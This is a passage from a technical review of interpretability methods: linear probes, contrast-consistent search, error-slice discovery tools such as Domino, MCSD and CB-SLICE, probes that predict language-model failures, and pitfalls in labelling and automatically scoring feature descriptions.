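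In these model families, changing the data hurt the probes' performance more than changing the model did. On a second collection, in which the safe prompts also sound harmful, the same probes' AUROC on the base models was only 0.67 to 0.84. A classifier using only sequences of letters in the prompt scored 0.73 on XSTest and 0.64 on the second collection, so the probes' lead over that classifier shrank to as little as 0.03. The thresholds transferred even less well. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of those in the second collection.

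### What the disagreements suggest

A probe is trained on labels for a concept that someone has already thought of, but its errors can suggest a concept that nobody had in mind. In the confounded example, the probe wrongly flags a1 and a2 and misses b1 and b2. Comparing the two pairs shows that the wrongly flagged texts are legal and the missed ones aren't. "Legal" then becomes a new candidate feature, even though nobody had labelled the texts for it.

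The false alarms from Tsatsos's probes suggest a candidate feature in the same way. At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. He concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. A researcher could label prompts separately for "sounds harmful" and "is harmful", include all four combinations, and train a probe for each label.

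A single disagreement between the probe and the label proves little, because the label may be wrong or the score may be close to the threshold. A property that many disagreements share is more interesting, but like any other candidate, it needs to be checked on new texts. This method finds a narrower range of concepts than clustering or a sparse autoencoder, because it mostly finds properties that occur with the labelled one in the training data. It would miss a feature unrelated to any label.

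### Contrasts without labels

Some methods try to find a direction for a known concept without labelled examples. In contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, every question appears once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". Exactly one of the two versions is true. The method looks for a detector p that minimises

[p(yes version) + p(no version) − 1]² + [min(p(yes version), p(no version))]²,

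on average over all questions. The first part requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second rules out the lazy solution of answering 0.5 every time, which would cost 0.25 per question. Beforehand, the method subtracts the average state of each group, so that the detector can't simply read whether the text ends in "yes" or "no".

Properties other than truth can also belong to exactly one version, such as being the answer most people would give. A detector that outputs 1 for the popular answer and 0 for the other has a loss of zero, so a low loss can't show that the direction represents truth. If a detector meets both conditions, so does its exact opposite, and someone has to look at labelled examples to find out which end means "true". *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, reports that CCS failed basic tests of generalisation on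 LLaMA 30B, as did the supervised probes. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models do have beliefs.

LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, use an instruction instead of a pair of answers. They put the same question Q, such as whether an object can be found in the desert, in front of every input x, and record how the state at the last token of the last layer changes:

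Δ(x) = h(Q followed by x) − h(x).

A person writes the question, and the model's own answers serve as the labels. The direction is the average state or change for inputs with the answer "yes" minus the average for inputs with the answer "no".

With 80 objects, adding the desert question raised the AUROC for predicting the model's answer from 0.91 to 0.94 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.86 to 0.96 in Gemma-2-9B. These figures use the best of several variants for each model, which inflates them somewhat. For the question of whether a prompt is malicious, with one of 18 datasets held out at a time, the AUROC rose only from 0.56 to 0.60 and from 0.62 to 0.66.

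The low scores for malicious prompts are surprising because the model computes its answer from the same state that the probe uses. An almost perfect linear detector for that answer must therefore exist, but logistic regression trained on about 1,700 prompts from other datasets failed to find it. A low probe score is thus poor evidence that the information is missing.

The model's answers often differed from the datasets' labels. In those cases, the probe matched the model's answer 69% of the time for Llama and 74% for Gemma. This is partly because the probe was trained with the model's answers as labels, but it shows that the probe hadn't merely learned to recognise the datasets. The prompts where the model's answer and the dataset's label differ would be a good place to look for what the model treats as malicious.

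An instruction can also define a property that has no word of its own. One question began with a story about Bob, who rode a desert animal in Egypt, so a camel fits but a lizard doesn't. In Llama, the resulting direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for "desert" (cosine −0.04), and it still separated camel from lizard when both were held out. In Gemma, the two directions were more similar (cosine 0.47).

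## Evidence from mistakes: mining errors

A network meant to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays may rely on chest drains, because doctors use drains to treat the condition. Such a network often misses collapsed lungs in patients without drains. As Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* explains, many X-ray collections don't record drains, so the error rate for these patients is hard to look up. But the network's mistakes are recorded, and they are concentrated in these patients.

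Error mining uses a model's mistakes as labels. Researchers can use these labels to look for slices, which are groups of inputs that share a property and have an unusually high error rate. They can also train a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the model will make a mistake.

Suppose a model performs a task on the eight texts and gets only b1, c1 and c2 wrong. These are three of the four texts with a negation. The average state is (1.3, 1.0) for the mistakes and (0.8, 0.28) for the correct answers, so the difference of means is (0.5, 0.72) and the halfway threshold is 0.99. The resulting probe flags a1, c1 and c2, so it catches two of the three mistakes and raises one false alarm.

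This probe misses b1 and b2 and flags a1, so it is not a negation detector. Its AUROC is 0.81 for negation but 0.94 for "legal", although the model gets only half of the legal texts wrong. The difference of means again reflects an imbalance in the data, since two of the three mistakes are legal texts but only two of the five correct answers are. The second number alone predicts the mistakes exactly as well as the probe does, with an AUROC of 0.80. A probe's success at predicting mistakes is therefore weak evidence of which feature is behind them.

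### Domino's error-aware clusters

Ordinary clustering ignores whether the network was right. Domino, a method from 2022, adds that information to a mixture model like the one used to describe regions of hidden states. It uses validation data because a network makes too few mistakes on its training data.

1. Embed every image with CLIP, a separate model that places images and texts in the same space. This gives each image a list of numbers z.
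2. Describe each slice j by its share of the data πⱼ, a normal distribution over the embeddings, and the probabilities of each correct label y and each prediction ŷ within the slice.
3. Compute the responsibility of each slice for each image, which is proportional to πⱼ N(z | μⱼ, Cⱼ) Pⱼ(y) Pⱼ(ŷ). Re-estimate the slices from these responsibilities and repeat until they settle.
4. Look for slices where labels and predictions disagree, and describe each one with the text whose embedding lies closest to it.

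An invented example shows how the last two factors in step 3 change the responsibilities. A model fails to recognise a car in a photograph, and there are two slices with equal shares. The photograph's densities under the two slices are 0.03 and 0.01, as in the earlier example of two regions, so closeness alone would give responsibilities of 0.75 and 0.25. In both slices 90% of the labels are "car", but the model predicts "car" for 90% of the first slice and only 10% of the second. The products are 0.03 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0027 and 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, which give responsibilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The photograph now belongs mostly to the second slice, where the model misses most of the cars, even though it is closer to the first.

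Because the label and the prediction are separate factors, missed cars and false alarms tend to end up in different slices. Stanford AI Lab suspects this is why the mixture model did 105% better than the next best way of forming slices. For a new, unlabeled image, one can leave out the label factor and use the responsibility as a detector's score.

Domino found that an ordinary image classifier performed poorly on race cars and on cars photographed from the inside. To measure how often it misses such groups, its developers trained 1,235 classifiers on data manipulated to make each one do badly on a known group. Domino recovered 36% of these groups, and its description exactly matched the group's name in 35% of cases. That was the best result among the methods they compared, but it means that a group's absence from Domino's output is very weak evidence that the model handles that group well.

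### Slices from a graph of neighbours

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, look for a slice directly, without dividing up the rest of the data. Their method, MCSD, connects each input to its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding and then gives every input i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. It chooses the weights that maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ,

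where lᵢ is the model's loss on input i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards inputs the model does badly on. The second rewards choosing inputs that are neighbours of each other. The weights may add up to at most a set fraction of the data, and the inputs with the highest weights form the slice.

We can connect each of the eight texts to its nearest neighbour, which gives the four pairs, and set the loss to 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Which texts the slice contains then depends on how large we allow it to be.

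| Size of the slice | Texts chosen | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | c1, c2 | Legal and contains a negation |
| 3 | b1, c1, c2 | The model got them wrong |
| 4 | b1, b2, c1, c2 | Contains a negation |

At size four, the group also includes b2, even though the model got it right, because b2 is the neighbour of b1. Including b2 gives a total of 3 + 4λ, while any other fourth text would give 3 + 2λ.

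MCSD then turns the slice into a detector by training a small neural network with the slice's members as positives and everything else as negatives. For the slice of four texts, these labels match the reader's labels for negation, so even a difference of means would give a good negation detector. For the slice of three, they are the mistake labels that produced the poor probe above. The researchers chose the slice size from experience, using 5% of small validation sets and 1% of larger ones, but the right size will usually be unknown.

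They compared the method with three others on dcbench, the benchmark from the work on Domino. It contains 886 cases with known bad groups of three kinds. The table shows precision at 10, the share of a method's ten top-ranked inputs that belong to the known group.

| Method | Misleading correlation in the training data | Rare subclass | Subclass with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
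| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |

MCSD also had the most compact slices, which is less impressive because it optimises for compactness. It found a slice of blond people in the CelebA photograph collection, and the faces sampled from that slice were all men. The network recognised blond hair in only 34% of the slice, compared with 76% of all blond people.

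The method also works on text. It found a slice of toxic comments that a toxicity classifier caught only 25% of the time, against 61% overall. ChatGPT compared ten comments from this slice with ten other toxic comments and described the first ten as critical of conservatism and protective of marginalised groups. The researchers read the comments and agreed that most were positive about minorities. The classifier may therefore have learned to treat a positive attitude towards minorities as a sign that a comment is harmless.

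A repair experiment gives some independent support for MCSD's slices. For a network that diagnoses chest X-rays, the slices contained frontal views of ill patients and side views of healthy ones. Adding such images to the training data raised accuracy on the worst group from 40% to 70%, while adding the same number of random images raised it to only 50%.

### Concept scores

The descriptions so far come from CLIP, ChatGPT or a human reader, and none of them has access to what happened inside the network. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A mistake must therefore come from wrong concept scores or from the way the network combines them.

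CB-SLICE starts by selecting concepts that have a large effect on the output. If the network assigns probability ĉ to a concept, the score is

(1 − ĉ) KL(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ KL(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ),

where ŷ is the original output, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the outputs after setting the concept to absent or present, and KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. The method averages this score over the mistakes for each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts. One problem is that the score is close to zero whenever the network is nearly certain about a concept, so this step could overlook a concept that the network gets confidently wrong.

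It then fits a mixture model to the concept scores of the misclassified inputs. Two extra terms favor slices whose members share both the true concept values and the network's predictions of them. To explain a slice, the method changes one concept at a time and measures how much each change alters the inputs' membership in the slice.

In a test with land birds and water birds, CB-SLICE found a slice of land birds that the network had wrongly scored as medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, so the wrong size pushed the network towards the wrong answer. Mistakes in this test are usually attributed to the background, because most land birds in the training data appear on land, but the network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In other slices, all the important concepts were correct but the combination was rare, such as blond hair on a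 man without a big nose. Fixing those mistakes requires more examples of the combination, whereas fixing the bird mistakes requires a better detector for size.

On four datasets with known bad groups, CB-SLICE reached a precision at 10 of 0.83 to 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino, when both analysed the same jointly trained bottleneck models. The comparison somewhat favours CB-SLICE because its concepts included the misleading properties, such as the background of the bird photographs. A slice that depends on a property not among the concepts would be much harder to find, and Konforti and colleagues list the need for complete and accurate concept labels as a limitation.

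### Tags before groups

Domino and MCSD form a group first and then describe it. Sometimes no sensible description exists, and automatic ones can be as odd as "a photo of setup by banana", an example quoted in *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025). *HiBug2* instead starts by describing every image with tags, then looks for combinations of tags on which the model does badly.

A language model that can read images proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the picture as a whole, such as pose, clutter and sharpness. It then tags every image with a value for each attribute. The algorithm counts the images that have each tag, then each combination of two tags, then three. Adding a tag cannot make a group larger, so once a combination has fewer than ten images, the algorithm can skip every larger combination that contains it. This made the search for combinations of four tags about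 510 times faster than checking all of them.

The groups have readable names from the start, but there are many of them. For a small classifier of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 listed 1,086 combinations of three tags on which accuracy was at least 20 points below average. For the smallest of four networks that detect body poses, it listed 11,357. Many of these combinations must overlap, and some will be due to chance. If a model is right 78% of the time, about 5% of random groups of ten images would score at least 20 points below its average by chance.

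Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of the combinations across models. The overlap was 86% for four object detectors but only 31% for three bear classifiers. They conclude that the detectors fail on images that are inherently hard, while the classifiers' mistakes depend more on their training data. Combinations that only one model fails on are therefore more interesting to someone looking for features, because a blurred or hidden object could cause mistakes in almost any network.

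Tagging first doesn't guarantee better results. In the comparison by Konforti and colleagues, HiBug2 reached a precision at 10 of only 0.25 to 0.50 on the same bottleneck models. It can find a group only if the language model has generated the right attribute, so it is better suited to known concepts than to properties that have no name. Domino, by contrast, could in principle find a group whose shared property nobody can describe.

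### What people guess from a slice

A slice helps name a feature only if someone can look at it and correctly describe what the model gets wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students. The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and collected 20 slices each from Domino and PlaneSpot for five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. As a baseline, they added 20 groups of randomly chosen mistakes.

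Each student saw 12 groups without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, they looked at 20 photographs with the model's mistakes marked, wrote down where they thought the model did badly, for example on "broccoli on pizza", and selected the photographs that fitted their description.

The researchers then checked the guesses on a new sample of photographs. CLIP ranked photographs of the same kind of object by how well they matched the guess, and the researchers picked up to 40 real matches from the ranking by hand. A guess counted as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photographs of the object. They found enough matches to check 136 of the 180 guesses.

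| Source of the group | Correct guesses | Photographs that fitted the guess, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino added 38 points over the baseline. PlaneSpot added 14, which was not statistically significant. More than a third of the guesses based on random mistakes were correct, so these mistakes were also more useful than one might expect.

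Guesses were no more likely to be correct when the slice looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a guess, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all guesses from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick out the mistakes within a larger group. For example, if a slice contains 15 photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong, there may be a hundred others that it got right. The students also often disagreed, with all three who saw the same slice giving equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices and three different descriptions for 30%.

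The study was small and its participants were students who were not experts on the model or the data, but it gives a good reason to test descriptions on held-out data.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger benchmark with slices that people defined. Three computer vision researchers studied the mistakes of four object detectors and a segmentation model (which outlines objects pixel by pixel) and described 42 typical failures. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours marking which objects fitted each description.

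The method in the same paper starts from a written guess, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and never forms a cluster. A model that reads images and text gives each object a score for how well it fits the guess,

c = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no),

where "yes" and "no" stand for the strength of the model's two possible answers. The guess survives if the detector's error rises with c. On the detection slices, the method had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best of the older methods.

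Testing for a rising error is a good idea, because a real cause of mistakes should do more harm when it is more pronounced. But the basic version accepts a guess if the error rises steeply within any single stretch of the ranking, and a stretch can contain as few as five objects, so noise alone could often produce such a rise. Zhang and colleagues also describe a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation. Real data would presumably be harder than the benchmark, because the researchers removed all mistakes outside the 42 slices from it.

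### Predicting a mistake before the answer

The slices above come mostly from outside the network, but a probe can predict mistakes from the network's hidden states. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict, before a language model started writing, whether it would solve a maths or programming problem. They had each model answer the problems several times and used the results as labels. The input to the probe was the hidden state at one of the formatting tokens that follow the question at the end of the prompt. They chose the layer and the token using validation data.

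They compared the probes with two simple classifiers, one based on word frequencies in the question and the other on the question's length. The table gives the AUROC on three collections of maths problems.

| Model | What counts as success | Success rate | Probe | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | One answer | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | One answer | 81% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
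| Qwen2.5-1.5B | One answer | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, little reasoning | Most common of five answers | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, much reasoning | Most common of five answers | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

For the two maths models, the hidden state clearly contains more information about success than the wording of the question does. But for the general Qwen model, question length predicted failure better than the linear probe did, with longer questions more likely to fail. On programming problems, the probe was only slightly better than word frequencies for several models, and slightly worse for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (0.81 against 0.83).

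The fall from 0.78 to 0.64 for GPT-OSS should be interpreted with care because the figures are averages over three collections, one of which has only 30 questions. With much reasoning, the model got 28 of those right, so part of the average depends on two mistakes. However, a similar decline occurred on 2,975 problems from a school competition, where the rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The correlation for word frequencies also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25. One explanation is that a strong model's few remaining mistakes are harder to predict from any source. It also seems plausible that a state recorded before the reasoning starts contains little information about a mistake made thousands of words later.

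The competition problems have difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes for this difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the ratings, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for probes of the model's own success. Difficulty for people is therefore an obvious confound in any probe for mistakes. But the probes seem to detect more than this, because those for GPT-OSS predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did at every level of reasoning.

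A probe like this can be useful even if nobody knows what it detects. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probe predictions to send each problem to the cheapest model that was likely to solve it. On one collection of problems, this matched the accuracy of the most expensive model at about 30% of the cost. To find a feature using the probe, someone still has to work out what, apart from human difficulty, separates its high and low scores. The probe is also unlikely to work everywhere, since the correctness probes of Stacey and colleagues did badly on new tasks.

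### The right answer in the state

A model can make a mistake because it never worked out the answer, or because it did but then failed to use it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tried to separate these cases with a task in which they knew exactly what the model had to remember. Each prompt contained eight noun-action pairs, then 64 random tokens as a distraction, then a request for the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs changed in every prompt, so the model couldn't have learned them in training.

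The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the correct action from the hidden state at the end of the question. They used 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters and split the 600 prompts in each run equally among training the probe, choosing the layer and testing.

On the prompts that a model got wrong, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions in the prompt. To check that the probe hadn't only learned which words were in the prompt or which came last, the researchers kept the pairs the same and changed only the noun in the question. In 15 of the 16 models, the probe's answer changed to match the new noun at a rate well above chance.

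The hidden state therefore contains some information about the right answer even when the output is wrong. But the probe was also wrong on about two thirds of these prompts, so this result doesn't show that the model usually "knew" the answer. A useful comparison would be how often the model's second choice is correct. If it often is, a slightly different way of reading the same state should be able to find the right answer.

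The probe can also help detect the model's mistakes. Ravulapalli and colleagues count the probe's confidence as positive if it agrees with the model's output and as negative if it disagrees. If the probe is 90% confident of "repair", the score is 0.9 when the model answers "repair" and −0.9 when it answers "clean". They add the sign because the probe can be confidently right when the model is wrong, so its confidence alone detects mistakes no better than the model's own.

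This score's AUROC for detecting mistakes was 0.079 higher than that of the model's confidence (95% confidence interval 0.036 to 0.126). It was only 0.025 higher than that of the entropy of the model's answers, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, and the interval for that difference included zero. There is therefore little reason to prefer the probe to entropy for detecting mistakes on this task, since entropy needs no hidden states. However, the disagreement score also indicates what the correct answer might have been.

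### Missing answers and mixed causes

The most basic limitation of error mining is that it requires known correct answers. These are easy to get for maths problems and for prompts that researchers construct themselves, but much harder for advice or long summaries. However, the answers are needed only to build and test a detector. In six models, the disagreement probe still outperformed the model's own confidence on new vocabulary and new distracting text without retraining.

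A second difficulty is that the label "wrong" covers many different problems. In the eight texts, the model may have failed on b1 because of the negation and on c1 and c2 because of a difficult legal term. A single probe would mix the two causes into one direction, which might not match either. It helps to group the mistakes before training any detector, or to divide them by type, as Domino does with missed objects and false alarms. Comparing a probe with the output can also separate mistakes where the state contains the right answer from those where it apparently doesn't.

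### Wrong labels and borrowed embeddings

An apparent mistake can be a correct answer on a mislabelled example. Among photographs labelled "not blond" in CelebA, both Domino and a simple ranking by loss selected women with brown hair and women who were in fact blond. Yu and colleagues identify the blond women as label noise. The network classified them correctly, so these examples are evidence of errors in the labels rather than a weakness in the network.

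Even one wrong label can matter when there are few mistakes. If the label for b1 were wrong and the model had answered correctly, the only real mistakes would be c1 and c2, and they would suggest "legal text with a negation" as the candidate instead of "negation". Someone should therefore check a sample of the mistakes by hand before interpreting a slice. A slice full of wrong labels is still useful to find, because people can correct the labels.

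A more serious objection for our purposes is that many of these methods group inputs using a different model's embedding. Domino and MCSD use CLIP for images. A slice of race cars shows that CLIP represents race cars as similar and that the studied network often gets them wrong. The studied network might have no feature for race cars, which could even be why it makes these mistakes.

Switching to the network's own hidden states can make slice discovery less precise. In Domino's tests, precision at 10 was 15 points lower with the trained network's activations than with embeddings that combine images and text. It is probably better to find the slice with CLIP and then train a probe on the studied network's hidden states, using the slice's members as positives and similar inputs from outside the slice as negatives. If the probe works on held-out data, the hidden states at least contain information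 about the property. CB-SLICE avoids the problem in another way, but only for networks trained with a concept bottleneck.

Grouping mistakes by influence also relies on the studied network, because influence scores are based on its gradients and not on another model's measure of similarity. An influence score estimates how much the loss on one input would change if a particular training example had more weight. Two mistakes with similar scores across the training data probably have a similar origin, such as the same few mislabelled examples. The scores only link mistakes to training examples, so a researcher would still have to look for a corresponding feature in the hidden states.

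### Features that cause no mistakes

Error mining can't find a feature that has no connection with mistakes. If the model had answered all eight texts correctly, error mining would have found no evidence for "negation" or "legal", however clearly the hidden states represented them. This problem gets worse as models improve. In the test with nouns and actions, the largest Qwen model was right on 98% of the prompts. That left about four mistakes in each test set of 200, and the researchers didn't report the probe's accuracy on so few.

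A finer measure than right or wrong can help. MCSD uses the loss, which also distinguishes confident correct answers from less confident ones, and having the model answer a question repeatedly gives a success rate instead of a single result. Researchers can also look for groups with unusually few mistakes, since a feature that helps the model should make errors rarer. But error mining would miss a feature that doesn't affect performance, such as one for the language of a question that the model answers equally well in any language. Clustering or a sparse autoencoder would be much more likely to find it.

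## Turning a candidate into a labelled dataset

Clusters, latents, probes and error slices all give a score for each hidden state. Researchers need labelled texts to find out what a score responds to, and how they choose and label those texts can make a poor candidate look good.

### From scores to labels

Suppose a detector seems to respond to negation. A researcher could build the dataset in six steps.

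1. Split a large collection of texts into a development part and a held-out part. Snippets from the same document should go to the same part, because they share topics and phrases.
2. Score the development texts and set a provisional threshold. For a latent this can be zero, for a cluster it is membership, and for a weighted sum it could be the score that flags the top 1% of texts.
3. Sample texts from the whole range of scores, including those far below the threshold.
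4. Add near misses, which resemble the high-scoring texts but may lack the property.
5. Have people or a language model label the sample without seeing the scores.
6. Use these labels to choose the final threshold, then label a sample of the held-out part in the same way and test the detector on it without changing anything.

For step 3, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups documents by a latent's highest activation in each one, adds a group of inactive documents, and samples from every group. High-scoring texts make up a far larger share of this sample than of the collection, so the dataset should record the size of each group. If someone labels 20 texts from a group of 9,000, each label represents 450 texts in estimates for the whole collection.

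The choice of near misses depends on which explanations the researcher wants to tell apart. "Not only the tenant but also the landlord paid" contains the word "not" but doesn't deny that anyone paid. "The tenant refused to pay" has a negative meaning but no negation word. If the detector flags only the first sentence, it probably responds to the word "not" rather than to negative meaning.

Labels can also come from records or rules. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) studied AI agents that can call external tools. They took the label "tool needed" from the next action in a recorded run and used groups of keywords to label each action as low, medium or high risk. A probe trained on the risk labels learns whatever the keywords pick out, which may differ from actual risk.

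The final threshold should minimise the total of misses and false alarms on the development texts, with each type of error weighted by its seriousness and the texts weighted to match the proportions of the real collection. The threshold may need to be reset for a new collection, as happened with the probes for harmful requests.

### Circular labels

If we skip step 5 and use the detector's outputs as labels, the detector's errors become errors in the dataset. In the absorption example, the "negation" latent would label b1 and b2 "yes" and the other six texts "no", including c1 and c2, which also contain a negation. A probe could learn these labels perfectly, and nothing in the dataset would show that half of the texts with a negation are mislabelled.

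Such labels accurately record what the detector does, so they are useful for describing it or for training a copy that needs less compute. But they can't show that it tracks a concept, because any detector, even one with random weights, matches labels made from its own output. The dataset therefore needs separate columns for the detector's output and the reader's label. For this latent, comparing the columns gives a precision of 100% (both flagged texts contain a negation) and a recall of 50% (it flags two of the four texts that contain one).

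A less obvious circularity arises when a reader looks at the high-scoring texts, decides they are about negation, and then labels the same texts for negation. The reader chose the concept to fit those texts, so we should expect good agreement. The reader has to fix the concept before anyone labels the texts that test it.

### Rare properties

Suppose 1% of 10,000 texts contain the property, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It finds 90 of the 100 positives and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 negatives. Only 90 of the 585 flagged texts are correct, a precision of about 15%. In general, for a share of positives π, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

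precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The same detector would have a precision of 95% if there were equal numbers of positives and negatives. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for its precision to reach even 50% in the real collection.

A language model used as a judge has the same problem. If it labels 97% of positives and 97% of negatives correctly and reads all 10,000 texts, it will produce 297 false positives and 97 true ones. If it reads only the 585 texts the detector flagged, about 87 true positives and 15 false ones remain, a precision of 85%. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which is optimistic because both can easily mislabel a near miss.

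Recall is harder to measure because the 9,415 unflagged texts contain only 10 positives. A random sample of 500 unflagged texts would have a 58% chance of containing none. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold should help if most of the missed texts score only slightly too low. It wouldn't help much with absorption, where the missed texts can score zero.

### The best of many

In the earlier example, the best of 5,796 random detectors scored roughly 0.68 by luck. The same calculation works for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. For m positives and n negatives, the AUROC of a useless score has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

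√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

With 72 texts of each kind, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard deviation of about 0.048. The highest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16,384 useless detectors will have an AUROC of about 0.5 + 4.0 × 0.048 = 0.69. On 144 new texts, that detector's AUROC will be 0.5 on average, and between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of cases.

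The calculation assumes that the scores are unrelated to the labels and to each other, that they have no ties, and that AUROC is approximately normal. Real latents often violate these assumptions. If many of them respond to the same things, there are effectively fewer than 16,384 chances, and the best will score lower. Sparse latents also have many ties at zero, so one that is active on only five of the 144 texts can't score above 0.535. But allowing a detector's sign to be flipped doubles the number of chances and raises the expected best score to 0.70.

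More labels help, since with about 270 positives and 270 negatives the best score among useless candidates would be around 0.60. Researchers still need held-out labels and can use them only once. If they test a second candidate on those labels after the first fails, the labels become part of the selection.

### Automatic descriptions

Reading texts for 16,384 latents by hand is impractical, so researchers usually have a language model describe each latent and a language-model judge test the description. Three tests are common. In simulation scoring, the judge uses the description to predict the latent's value on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection scoring, the judge uses the description to identify which texts should activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge classifies whether the marked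 tokens fit the description.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats the description as a yes-or-no classifier that anyone can use to label texts. The detection score measures how well these labels match whether the latent is active. The table shows this comparison for the latent that is active only for b1 and b2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active texts labelled correctly and the share of inactive texts labelled correctly.

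| Description | Texts it labels "yes" | Balanced accuracy if the inactive texts are n1 and n2 | Balanced accuracy with all six inactive texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a negation | b1, b2, c1, c2 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Is not legal text | n1, n2, b1, b2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Contains a negation and is not legal text | b1, b2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With only n1 and n2 as negatives, the test can't distinguish the first description from the third. Many real tests are this easy. For example, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used five activating and five random texts per feature, with GPT-4o-mini as both the writer and the judge. If a concept is rare, five random texts will hardly ever include a near miss. When one model fills both roles, the judge may also share the writer's mistakes.

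*Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that detection penalises slightly broad descriptions only a little, but penalises narrow ones heavily because they miss activating texts. A test in which a language model writes new texts from the description has the opposite bias. The description "contains a negation" would score badly on it if half of the new texts were legal. Using both tests therefore better shows whether a description is too broad or too narrow.

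Neither test shows that a description belongs to one latent in particular. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proves that two latents with the same description and the same pattern of active and inactive texts must get the same detection score. The description may name something that a whole group of latents shares. A sensible remedy is to use texts that activate related latents but not this one as negatives. (Descriptions that pass all these tests can still fail when researchers steer the model with the feature.)

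### Scores that don't need the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found another problem with the test texts. The website Neuronpedia stores fuzzing tests for latents of the language model GPT-2 small. Its activating examples are 17-token snippets cut out around the token where the latent's value is highest. That token is in the middle of the snippet in 91% of cases, so the marked tokens in an activating example usually include the middle one.

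For 500 random latents, a rule that outputs "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the description. Language models given the description averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. If the marks in the negatives were placed at random, the rule would score only 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a rule that used only the number of marks, not their uncertain positions, scored 0.969.

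In the few examples where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, the language models rarely chose that answer, so they may not have relied on this shortcut. But a high score on such a test is still weak evidence for a description, since a judge could get it without understanding the description. Positive and negative snippets should therefore have similar peak positions and numbers of marks.

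A good control is to give the judge the description of a different latent. On text cut at random positions, a commercial model's simulation score fell from 0.331 with the right descriptions to 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open eight-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.194 to 0.019. The judges clearly used the descriptions, although the correlation with the real activations was modest.

### Several descriptions for one detector

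Some detectors respond to more than one thing, like the latent for mathematical transforms that also responded to the Transformers franchise. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) proposed writing several descriptions for each such detector. PRISM works on single neurons as well as latents.

1. Collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the detector's average activations.
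2. Turn each excerpt into a list of numbers with a separate embedding model, and group the excerpts into five clusters with k-means.
3. Show a language model the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster and ask for a description.

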